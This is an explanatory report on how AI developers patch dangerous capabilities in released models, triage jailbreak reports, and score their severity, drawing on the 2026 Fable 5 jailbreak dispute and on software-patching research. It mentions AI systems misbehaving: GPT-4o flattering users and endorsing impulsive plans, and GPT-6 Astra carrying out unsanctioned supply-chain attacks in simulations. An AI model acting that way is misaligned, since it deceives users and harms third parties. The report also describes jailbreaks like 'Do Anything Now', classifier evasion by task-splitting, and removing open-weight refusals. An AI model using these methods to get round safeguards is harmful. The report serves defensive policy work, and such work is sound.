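# Emergency fixes for dangerous capabilities in released AI models, and what speed costs

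## What can be changed in an AI model after release

An emergency patch is a change that an AI developer makes to a released model, or to the service around it, within hours, days or a few weeks of discovering a problem. The problem is usually a dangerous capability, which is something the model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a virus. Developers look for such capabilities before release and add safeguards to stop anyone from using the ones they find. Either step can fail, and the developer may not find out until the model has many users.

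Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable model for the general public. It has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model can do) as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, an arrangement developers call trusted access. On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models for all users to comply with a US export-control order. The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious this one was. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new filter against the reported technique, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model's successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with looser safeguards. They intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for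 some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### One request, layer by layer

Most people use a model like Fable 5 through a hosted service, where the weights stay on computers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. A request, such as one to find weak points in a piece of software, passes through several layers before the user gets an answer, and the developer can change each layer separately.

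The service checks the user's account first, so in an emergency the developer can block one user or a group, cap the number of requests per hour, or cut off everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with released models, lists these restrictions alongside output filters and bans on particular uses. Closing one account takes minutes, but closing a whole model takes longer. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

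The service then puts a system prompt, standing instructions in ordinary language, ahead of the user's words. A developer can rewrite this prompt in minutes without training the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, made the model flatter users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which removed much of the bad effect. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the current version of the model with an earlier one, which took about 24 hours.

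A developer can also add an input classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. How long this takes depends on the type of classifier, according to a survey of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The quickest option is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. This is plausibly a day's work, but running the extra model on every request is expensive, and attackers can get round it by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps. A probe, which is a simple test on the numbers the main model computes while it processes text, costs little to run and can be retrained quickly, but it generally needs retraining for each new version of the model. A model trained specifically as a classifier takes longest to build. Anthropic produced the new one for Fable 5 in under three weeks.

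Every classifier also has a threshold, which the developer can tighten in minutes. A tighter threshold lets fewer harmful requests through (false negatives) but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

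Good repairs take longest when they involve the model's weights. Rolling back to an older version takes about a day, but it helps only if that version lacks the fault. Otherwise the developer has to alter the current weights. Model editing makes a small, targeted change meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or a skill. A developer can also train the model to refuse more requests, which leaves the underlying capability intact. Any of these may take little computing time, but finding out what else the change has altered can take weeks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a modest amount of retraining on a small dataset may restore an "unlearned" skill, and developers currently rely more on measures outside the weights.

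To answer a request about software, a model may run code or search the web. The developer can disable these tools, cut the model's network access, or require a person to approve each action. These are settings, so changing them takes minutes or hours. A model that can no longer run code can't test an attack, though it may still describe a weakness in code it reads.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. It takes about as long to build or retrain as an input classifier, and it catches answers that look harmful even when the request looked innocent. In minutes, a developer can also add a fixed filter for a known string of text, but it will miss the same content in other words.

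When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, the service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic put these fallbacks at under 5% of sessions. A developer that already has such a system can probably send all requests on a subject to the fallback model within hours. Reducing the range of affected requests again takes longer. Fable 5 launched with most biology and chemistry requests falling back to Opus 4.8, and the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% came two months later, on 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

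Last, the service keeps a log. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests. A log doesn't stop attacks by itself, but after a flaw is discovered, investigators can use the log to find out within hours or days whether anyone has already exploited it, provided that the developer was already keeping records.

### Three different discoveries

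The right layer to change depends on what has gone wrong, and people often use the same alarmed words for three different events. O'Brien and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2023 between dangerous capabilities, behaviours and uses.

Sometimes a released model can do more than its tests showed. The developer then has no safeguard for the new skill and may not know how far it extends. Broad measures suit this case, such as sending all questions on the subject to a fallback model, giving trusted access to people who need the skill, and reducing the model's tools. A precise classifier has to wait until someone has worked out what it should block. Anthropic found a mild case of this before launch, when it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised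 protein models, although it had not explicitly trained them for this. Partly because of results like that one, the company stopped relying on a classifier for a narrow set of bioweapons questions and sent most biology questions to the fallback model.

A safeguard over a known capability can also fail, as in the June jailbreak. Anthropic already knew that the model was good at finding software flaws and was offering Mythos 5 to partners for that reason. In such a case the developer should fix the safeguard that failed, because removing the skill from shared weights would take it away from the trusted partners too. The developer can retrain the classifier on the reported technique, tighten its threshold and close the accounts of anyone who abused the gap. A narrow jailbreak, which works on few harmful requests, leaves more time for these repairs than a universal one, which works across a wide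 range. The main worry about a quick repair is that it won't cover variants, which reach the same harmful result by a different route.

In the remaining case, the model does harm that nobody asked for, as GPT-4o did when it flattered users. In September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found another example in simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than the company's earlier models. Closing accounts doesn't help in such cases because the user did nothing wrong, and an input classifier has only an innocent request to check. A rollback or a new system prompt may help. If the model acts on its own through tools, limiting those tools and checking its actions seem to be better first measures.

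### Why capabilities surface after release

A model can become more capable even if its developer doesn't change its weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed how this happened with the models of that time and found five ways: teaching a model to use tools; better prompting; scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's work, for instance by passing sub-tasks between copies of it; generating many answers and choosing the best; and producing better data for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

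Compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of such different techniques in a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*. Asking a model to reason step by step, which took no training compute to develop, had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions with a web browser had a gain above 13 on one benchmark and used about 0.01% of the original training compute. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

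These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results rather than their own experiments, and a gain in one area often does not carry over to another. The low cost is the more important finding for emergency patches. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many people can afford to prompt, equip or fine-tune one, so an outsider may well find a hidden capability before the developer does.

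By 2026, the very simple technique of letting a model work for longer had become important. Tests of AI agents usually stop after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising that limit. The institute estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could finish hacking tasks that take a person around 40 minutes 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it could finish tasks that take around 4 hours at the same rate. In a separate exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests earlier would have recorded a failure for something the model could do.

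Longer runs do not help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains appear strongest where a model can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can test whether an attack works. AISI also expects more users to be able to afford large budgets as the price per token falls. If so, a released model can become more dangerous even though its weights and safeguards have not changed.

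Outside testers find further problems because there are many of them and they try different things. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, and produced no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the government was acting on a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found.

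Pre-release tests also miss problems they don't measure. When OpenAI prepared a model update in 2025, it had no test for flattery. The update scored well on other tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

### When anyone can download the weights

Nearly all of these layers belong to the hosted service, and they disappear when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o because it held the only copies in use. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading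 more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights and remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning. They also run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor what they do, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026).

The developer can still stop distributing the weights, publish a corrected version and warn people not to use the old one. It can also ask hosting sites and cloud companies to drop the faulty version. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach those companies, because most users depend on them to get or run the weights, but that operators abroad would be harder to reach. These steps make a model harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

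Most of the useful work has to be done before release. Casper and colleagues suggest offering partial access first, so that the developer can watch for surprises while it can still change its plans. They also discuss removing dangerous material from the training data. This has clearly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Training a model to resist tampering can at best make tampering laborious.

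### Speed against testing

The developer of a hosted model can choose between fixes that differ mainly in how long they take. A temporary fix can go out the same day and is meant to stop harm until a better fix replaces it. A durable fix is meant to stay. It either removes the cause or blocks it with side effects that the developer has tested and finds tolerable. A durable fix may take weeks or months, during which the capability would remain usable if no other fix were in place.

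The GPT-4o episode suggests why rushed fixes are risky. The faulty update had been through OpenAI's ordinary checks, which are more than an emergency patch is likely to get. OpenAI took about a day even to return to a known older version, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of users first and spreads if nothing breaks, would catch some mistakes but would leave everyone else on the unpatched model in the meantime. Releasing a patch earlier shortens the exposure but leaves less time for testing, so the developer has to decide how much testing to give up for each day saved.

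## Judging how serious the discovery is

A developer can't decide how much testing to skip until it roughly knows how much harm the discovery could do. The first report is usually a poor guide, because it describes alarming behavior that someone may have seen only once, or with tools the developer doesn't have. Triage turns that report into an estimate of harm. It has five steps, though a developer in a hurry will run some of them at the same time.

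### From a report to an estimate

Developers start by reproducing the finding. This can be hard because a model's performance varies substantially with the prompt, tools, scaffolding, time allowed and user's skill, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. If they can't reproduce it, the report may be wrong, or they may have used a different set-up. They need the exact prompts, the model version, the tools it had and the number of attempts, including failures. They should also check how much of the output is correct. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws in a program and only two are real, the attacker still has to do most of the expert work.

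Staff then give the same task to weaker models and to rivals' models. If a model that has been on sale for a year does just as well, the jailbreak has given attackers little they didn't already have. Rivals can help. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

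The comparison has to cover safeguards as well as skill, because a rival model may be able to do the task and still refuse. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If two models do equally well on a capability test but only one has safeguards that cheap to break, only that model makes the skill close to public.

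The comparison helps the developer estimate uplift, meaning what the discovered capability adds to the tools attackers already have. A successful test isn't enough to estimate this. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it would occur and determining its consequences. Passing a hacking test shows that a hazard exists and gives a partial idea of its frequency. The developer still has to work out who would use the skill, against what, and what would happen next.

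A model can also give attackers uplift without teaching them a new skill. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) counts increases in the scale and speed of attacks as uplift, along with new threats from autonomous agents. An attacker who could already find one flaw a week by hand gains a lot from finding a hundred.

To see how far the finding generalises, the developer tries the same technique on other harmful tasks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes how users could attach it to almost any forbidden request, from hacking to chemical weapons. A jailbreak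 that looks limited on its first day may broaden later. When AISI tested Fable 5 before launch, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

Finally, the developer searches its logs for signs that someone has already used the technique. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method Anthropic uses for this. After each answer, the service adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a separate, stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

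Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out anything that both systems miss. An empty search is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used a jailbreak, especially one that hides the purpose of a request from the model. A positive result is much more useful, since it shows that real attackers are interested. The priority score matters because a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

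### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

People can see the evidence from these steps and still disagree about how serious the discovery is. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale meant to give developers and governments a common vocabulary. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on it. The scale is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

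The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
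- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps professional hackers or only beginners, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to get that output. A jailbreak might take great skill at prompting but produce something any hacker could have found in a manual.

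The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the scores in the order above, and *f* is the conversion from totals to levels, the provisional level *L* is

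*L* = 0 if *G* = 0, and otherwise *L* = *f*(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*).

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, however broad, easy to use or well known it is. If there is some gain, a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another, so a modest gain from a public, one-step technique may total as much as a large gain that only a few specialists can obtain. When somebody posts a confidential jailbreak, its discoverability goes from the bottom of the axis to the top, and the developer has to score it again.

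At the end, an assessor may use judgement to raise the provisional level, but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a jailbreak with no near-term remedy, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a textbook case of SQL injection, a widely taught way of inserting unauthorised commands into a database, rates CJS-0.

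The most instructive example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to point out this flaw in the code. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it in December 2021. The attacker has therefore gained something new, so *G* is above zero and the other axes count. Breadth would add nothing if the jailbreak worked only on this flaw. An assessor could still raise the final level, because Anthropic's reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software.

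Suppose someone gets the same answer from a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so *G* is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer that copies last year's level for a similar finding may get it badly wrong.

The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A developer that finds its model has an unexpected skill in biology, or does harm unprompted, can follow the same five steps but needs another way to summarise the result. The software-security organisation OWASP has drafted one candidate, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as data poisoning and misaligned agents.

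### Where the CNAS scheme would disagree

A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely.

| What the assessor asks | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, across all subjects |
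| Does it still work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The two schemes would differ most on a jailbreak that is universal and public but unlocks nothing new. "Do Anything Now", used on a weak model, is probably such a case. It scores 0 on the CJS scale. Under the CNAS scheme it would rank high for universality and diffusion and low for unlocks, and since CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, an official could still treat it as serious. There is a case for doing so, because a universal technique shows that the safeguard has failed for all kinds of requests, and the technique may also work on the developer's next, more capable model.

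CNAS and the CJS scale would also differ on depth. One jailbreak may get a single forbidden answer, while another keeps working as an agent plans and carries out an attack over many hours. CNAS would rank these differently even if the first answers were identical. An assessor using the CJS scale would have to count the difference under capability gain, where it is easy to miss. AISI's simulated attack suggests that depth should be scored separately. No model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens, and a jailbreak that stopped working after one reply couldn't have supported an attack of that length.

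The CJS scale, however, is better at rating a jailbreak as less serious when it takes a skilled prompter hundreds of attempts. CNAS would account for this only partly, through the question of how many people could reproduce the jailbreak.

The larger difference is over who does the scoring. CNAS wants the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run a standing process. They would take in each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate its severity, share the result within government and decide what to publish. The rating would determine the response, which could range from an ordinary patch to cutting off public access.

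### The Amazon report

The June dispute over Fable 5 is the best available test of these ideas because the people involved had to judge a real finding before either scheme existed. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government gave great weight to the report's source. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, and the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic at first called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A source's credibility is a good reason to investigate at once, but it is weak evidence of how much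 the finding would help an attacker.

CNAS writes that the Commerce Department issued the order that led to the model's suspension when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says it moved quickly. These accounts don't show whether the company was slow because, as Kahn notes, it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic published its comparison with other models on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in its range, could also produce the demonstration. The company concluded that the technique exposed none of the capabilities that distinguish its Mythos-class models and allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks out of caution.

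Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote international standards for disclosing software flaws, had reached a similar view earlier. Anthropic had shown her the report privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with planted flaws. She considered the requests defensive and argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

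Moussouris seems to have been half right about the fix. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, much as she predicted.

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero, which makes the report CJS-0. That evidence is fairly strong, because anyone with access to the other models and the report could check it, and the open letter named several of the same models two weeks earlier. But the published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Testing on known and planted flaws can't show whether the technique would have helped Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can, which is what an attacker would want it for. Anthropic says the technique did not expose such abilities, and reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily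 strong, but it has published less detail on this than on the comparison.

The other weak point is the description of the demonstration code as "routine", which seems too generous. In the list of uses that Anthropic published a few days later, developing exploits counts as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 should block, rather than as the low-risk work that overlaps with the safety margin. Weaker models could write the same code, though, so Fable 5 may still add no new capability.

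If an assessor put the capability gain slightly above zero, the other criteria on the scale would start to count. The technique was simple and worked on more than one flaw, although Moussouris describes manual work after the model's answers. It was public by 15 June, which would give it the top score for discoverability. The final level would depend on how low the gain was, but it could be well above what Anthropic's description suggests. Under the CNAS scheme, the finding would probably rank low for unlocks and limited for universality, with diffusion rising sharply in the days after the order. Neither assessment supports treating it as an emergency on the scale of a universal jailbreak, but nobody had published the comparison that shows this when the government acted on 12 June.

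### Objections to scoring

Developers have an interest in giving their own failures low severity scores. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen but contest the severity of findings and evaluate them internally by methods that outsiders can't see. Confidentiality agreements can then keep the researcher from making the disagreement public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' wider safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

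A published scale lets a researcher who disagrees with a rating at least say which axis is wrong. Anthropic's floor rule also stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. However, the rule doesn't stop a developer from scoring capability gain too low, and a zero on that axis ends the scoring. Capability gain most needs an outside check, but it is also the axis the developer knows most about, because it has the unreleased test results.

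The check could come from government, as CNAS suggests, or from a standards body. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter, argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and recommends that OWASP host it instead. The essay discloses that its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project. By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. That could spare developers from translating between rival scales, but the Forum's members are AI developers, so the essay's objection applies to its rating too.

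Choosing an outside reviewer may not settle how serious a discovery is. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had made the dispute worse, because the administration saw her as a political opponent. It would probably help if developers and governments agreed on reviewers before an incident.

With a moving baseline, if every company's model will help with some harmful task, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero. The developer with the weakest safeguards then sets the standard for everyone, and on FAR.AI's results that standard was under $300 in July. A jailbreak may still be serious when other models share the weakness, just as a software flaw that every scanner can find may still do great damage on machines that nobody has updated. The industry hasn't agreed on which baseline to use, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk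 Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice an open question.

Supporters of the baseline can reply that blocking something attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm and takes a useful tool away from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also observes that an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later. By Mitchell's account, however, Anthropic's draft can count a technique as severe even if it adds no new skill, provided it materially reduces the expertise, time or money that a harmful task requires. Pointing to another model that can do the same task therefore isn't a complete defence if that model is much slower or more expensive.

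Scoring a model's output without a baseline has its own drawbacks. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, had already built a jailbreak score from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* explains that the score combines how much prohibited content a model produces on set topics, from nerve agents to the text of Harry Potter, with measures of how widely the technique applies. This score doesn't fall when rival models become less safe, but it also can't distinguish dangerous secrets from information available in any library.

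The baseline seems right for deciding whether one developer should rush out a patch, because the patch can prevent only the harm that the developer's own model adds. It is a bad guide to what safeguards the whole industry should have. For that, FAR.AI proposes a separate minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already run.

Software security teams have also found that severity alone is a poor way to set priorities. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Security teams now add other tools, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and decision trees that lead directly to an action.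 The CJS scale has the same gap, because none of its axes cover whether anyone is actively using the jailbreak, or whether the jailbroken model is a customer-service chatbot or an agent with control of a company's servers. Anthropic mentions active use when it describes the jailbreaks that would get its fastest response, so the gap may be easy to close.

The remaining objection is that judging severity takes time. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon evidence with the government and others, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak could do a great deal in that time. Anthropic is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of incoming reports, and for the most severe class it promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". That promise doesn't cover the period before confirmation, when the developer knows least.

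The developer can act before triage is finished. Reproducing a finding and trying it on a few other models may take only hours, while estimating uplift properly and searching the logs are likely to take longer. If the early results can't rule out a large capability gain, the developer can tighten a classifier or send the affected subject to a fallback model, then finish the scoring with that measure in place. If the finding turns out to be CJS-0, the developer can undo the change, though some users will have had a few days of unnecessary refusals. That is acceptable if the alternative was a serious attack, but a developer that receives many reports can't add restrictions for every one, so it also needs to estimate how much harm each day of delay would cause.

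## How fast to ship: evidence from software patching

When a software company publishes a patch for a security flaw, an administrator can install it at once and risk breaking a working system, or wait and risk a break-in. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) gives a formula for making this choice. An AI developer can adapt the formula to decide when to release an emergency patch.

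### A formula for when to patch

After a patch comes out, the risk of an attack rises as more attackers learn about the flaw and somebody publishes a tool for exploiting it. But the risk from the patch itself falls, because other people install it first and complain if it breaks something. The patch stays the same while the administrator waits to find out whether it is faulty.

Let *q*(*t*) be the chance that a patch with no known faults at time *t* will turn out to be faulty, and *a*(*t*) the chance that an attacker will have broken in by time *t* if the system stays unpatched. *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, *H* the cost of recovering from a break-in, and *E* the cost of installing the patch. Beattie and colleagues advise installing it at the earliest time when

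*q*(*t*) · *R* + *E* ≤ *a*(*t*) · *H*.

Many patches cost almost nothing to install, so administrators can often ignore *E*. Dividing both sides by *R* then gives

*q*(*t*) ≤ *C* · *a*(*t*), where *C* = *H*/*R*.

If a break-in would cost ten times as much as a faulty patch, *C* is 10, and the administrator should accept a 20% risk of a faulty patch once the risk of a break-in reaches 2%.

Suppose an AI developer has just built a classifier that would block a known jailbreak. Nobody else will install it first, so *q*, the chance that it contains a serious fault, falls only if the developer tests it. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The chance of a serious fault starts at 20% and halves with each day of testing. Releasing a faulty classifier would cost $2 million. Each day of delay brings a 1% chance of a serious attack, so the expected cost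 of a day's delay is $200,000 if an attack would cost $20 million, or $20,000 if it would cost $2 million.

The developer could also use a temporary fix during testing, such as sending queries on the affected subject to a fallback model. Assume this stops 90% of attacks but costs $30,000 a day in lost use. If an attack would cost $20 million, each day of testing then costs $50,000 instead of $200,000. The table gives the expected costs in thousands of dollars.

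| Days of testing | Faulty patch alone | Total, $20m attack | Total, $2m attack | Total, $20m attack with temporary fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 220 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 140 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 650 | 110 | 200 |
| 4 | 25 | 825 | 105 | 225 |

Under the formula, the developer should release the classifier after one day for the $20 million attack, when the expected costs of a faulty patch and of an attack are both $200,000. For the $2 million attack, the release falls on day 3.

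Beattie and colleagues say total risk is lowest where the two risks are equal, but this isn't generally true. The developer should keep testing for as long as another day reduces the expected cost of a faulty patch by more than it raises the expected cost of an attack. For the $2 million attack, that means releasing on day 4 instead of day 3, which hardly matters. The error grows with the cost of an attack. If an attack would cost $200 million, a developer following the formula would test for about four hours, at a total expected cost of roughly $700,000, compared with $400,000 for releasing the classifier immediately.

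The temporary fix matters more than the exact release date. It cuts the lowest total cost for the $20 million attack from about $400,000 to $200,000 and gives the developer two or three days for testing. Beattie and colleagues left this option out because they reasoned that anyone who can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. That may be right for a web server, but an AI developer can block one subject and leave the rest of the model running.

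### How often repairs go wrong

The assumed 20% is close to what Beattie and colleagues found. They took 136 entries from a public catalogue of software flaws, dating from 1999 to 2001, and checked whether the vendor had later changed its patch. There was no patch to check for 24 entries. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or about 18%. Shostack, a co-author, put it at about one patch in six. Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, though one took 500 days. Vendors replaced 19 of the 20 patches, and three of the replacements were also faulty.

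Beattie and colleagues recommended installing patches after 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults seemed to slow at those points. They said they would have liked more data to be sure, and 20 faulty patches is a very small sample.

A later study, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), examined the code of fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which appear only when several operations overlap in a particular way, were incorrect most often, at 39%. Developers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This is a concern in emergencies, when the person on duty may not be the one who knows the system.

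Most of those bugs had nothing to do with security. The best count for security patches comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2018), which covers 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects. Of those flaws, 440 had needed more than one change, spread over more than a day. Li and Paxson read a random 50 of the 440 and found that the first patch had left part of the flaw open in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17. Applied to the whole collection, those rates imply that about 7% of security patches were incomplete and about 5% broke something. Both figures are probably too low, since Li and Paxson could find a follow-up fix only if it was in the flaw database or its author had mentioned the earlier patch.

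The delays in that study may be more useful to AI developers than the percentages. Software developers typically took 33 days to correct a patch that broke something, but 181.5 days to correct one that left a security hole. Users notice and complain when a program stops working, but often only an attacker has a reason to look for a hole that everyone believes is closed.

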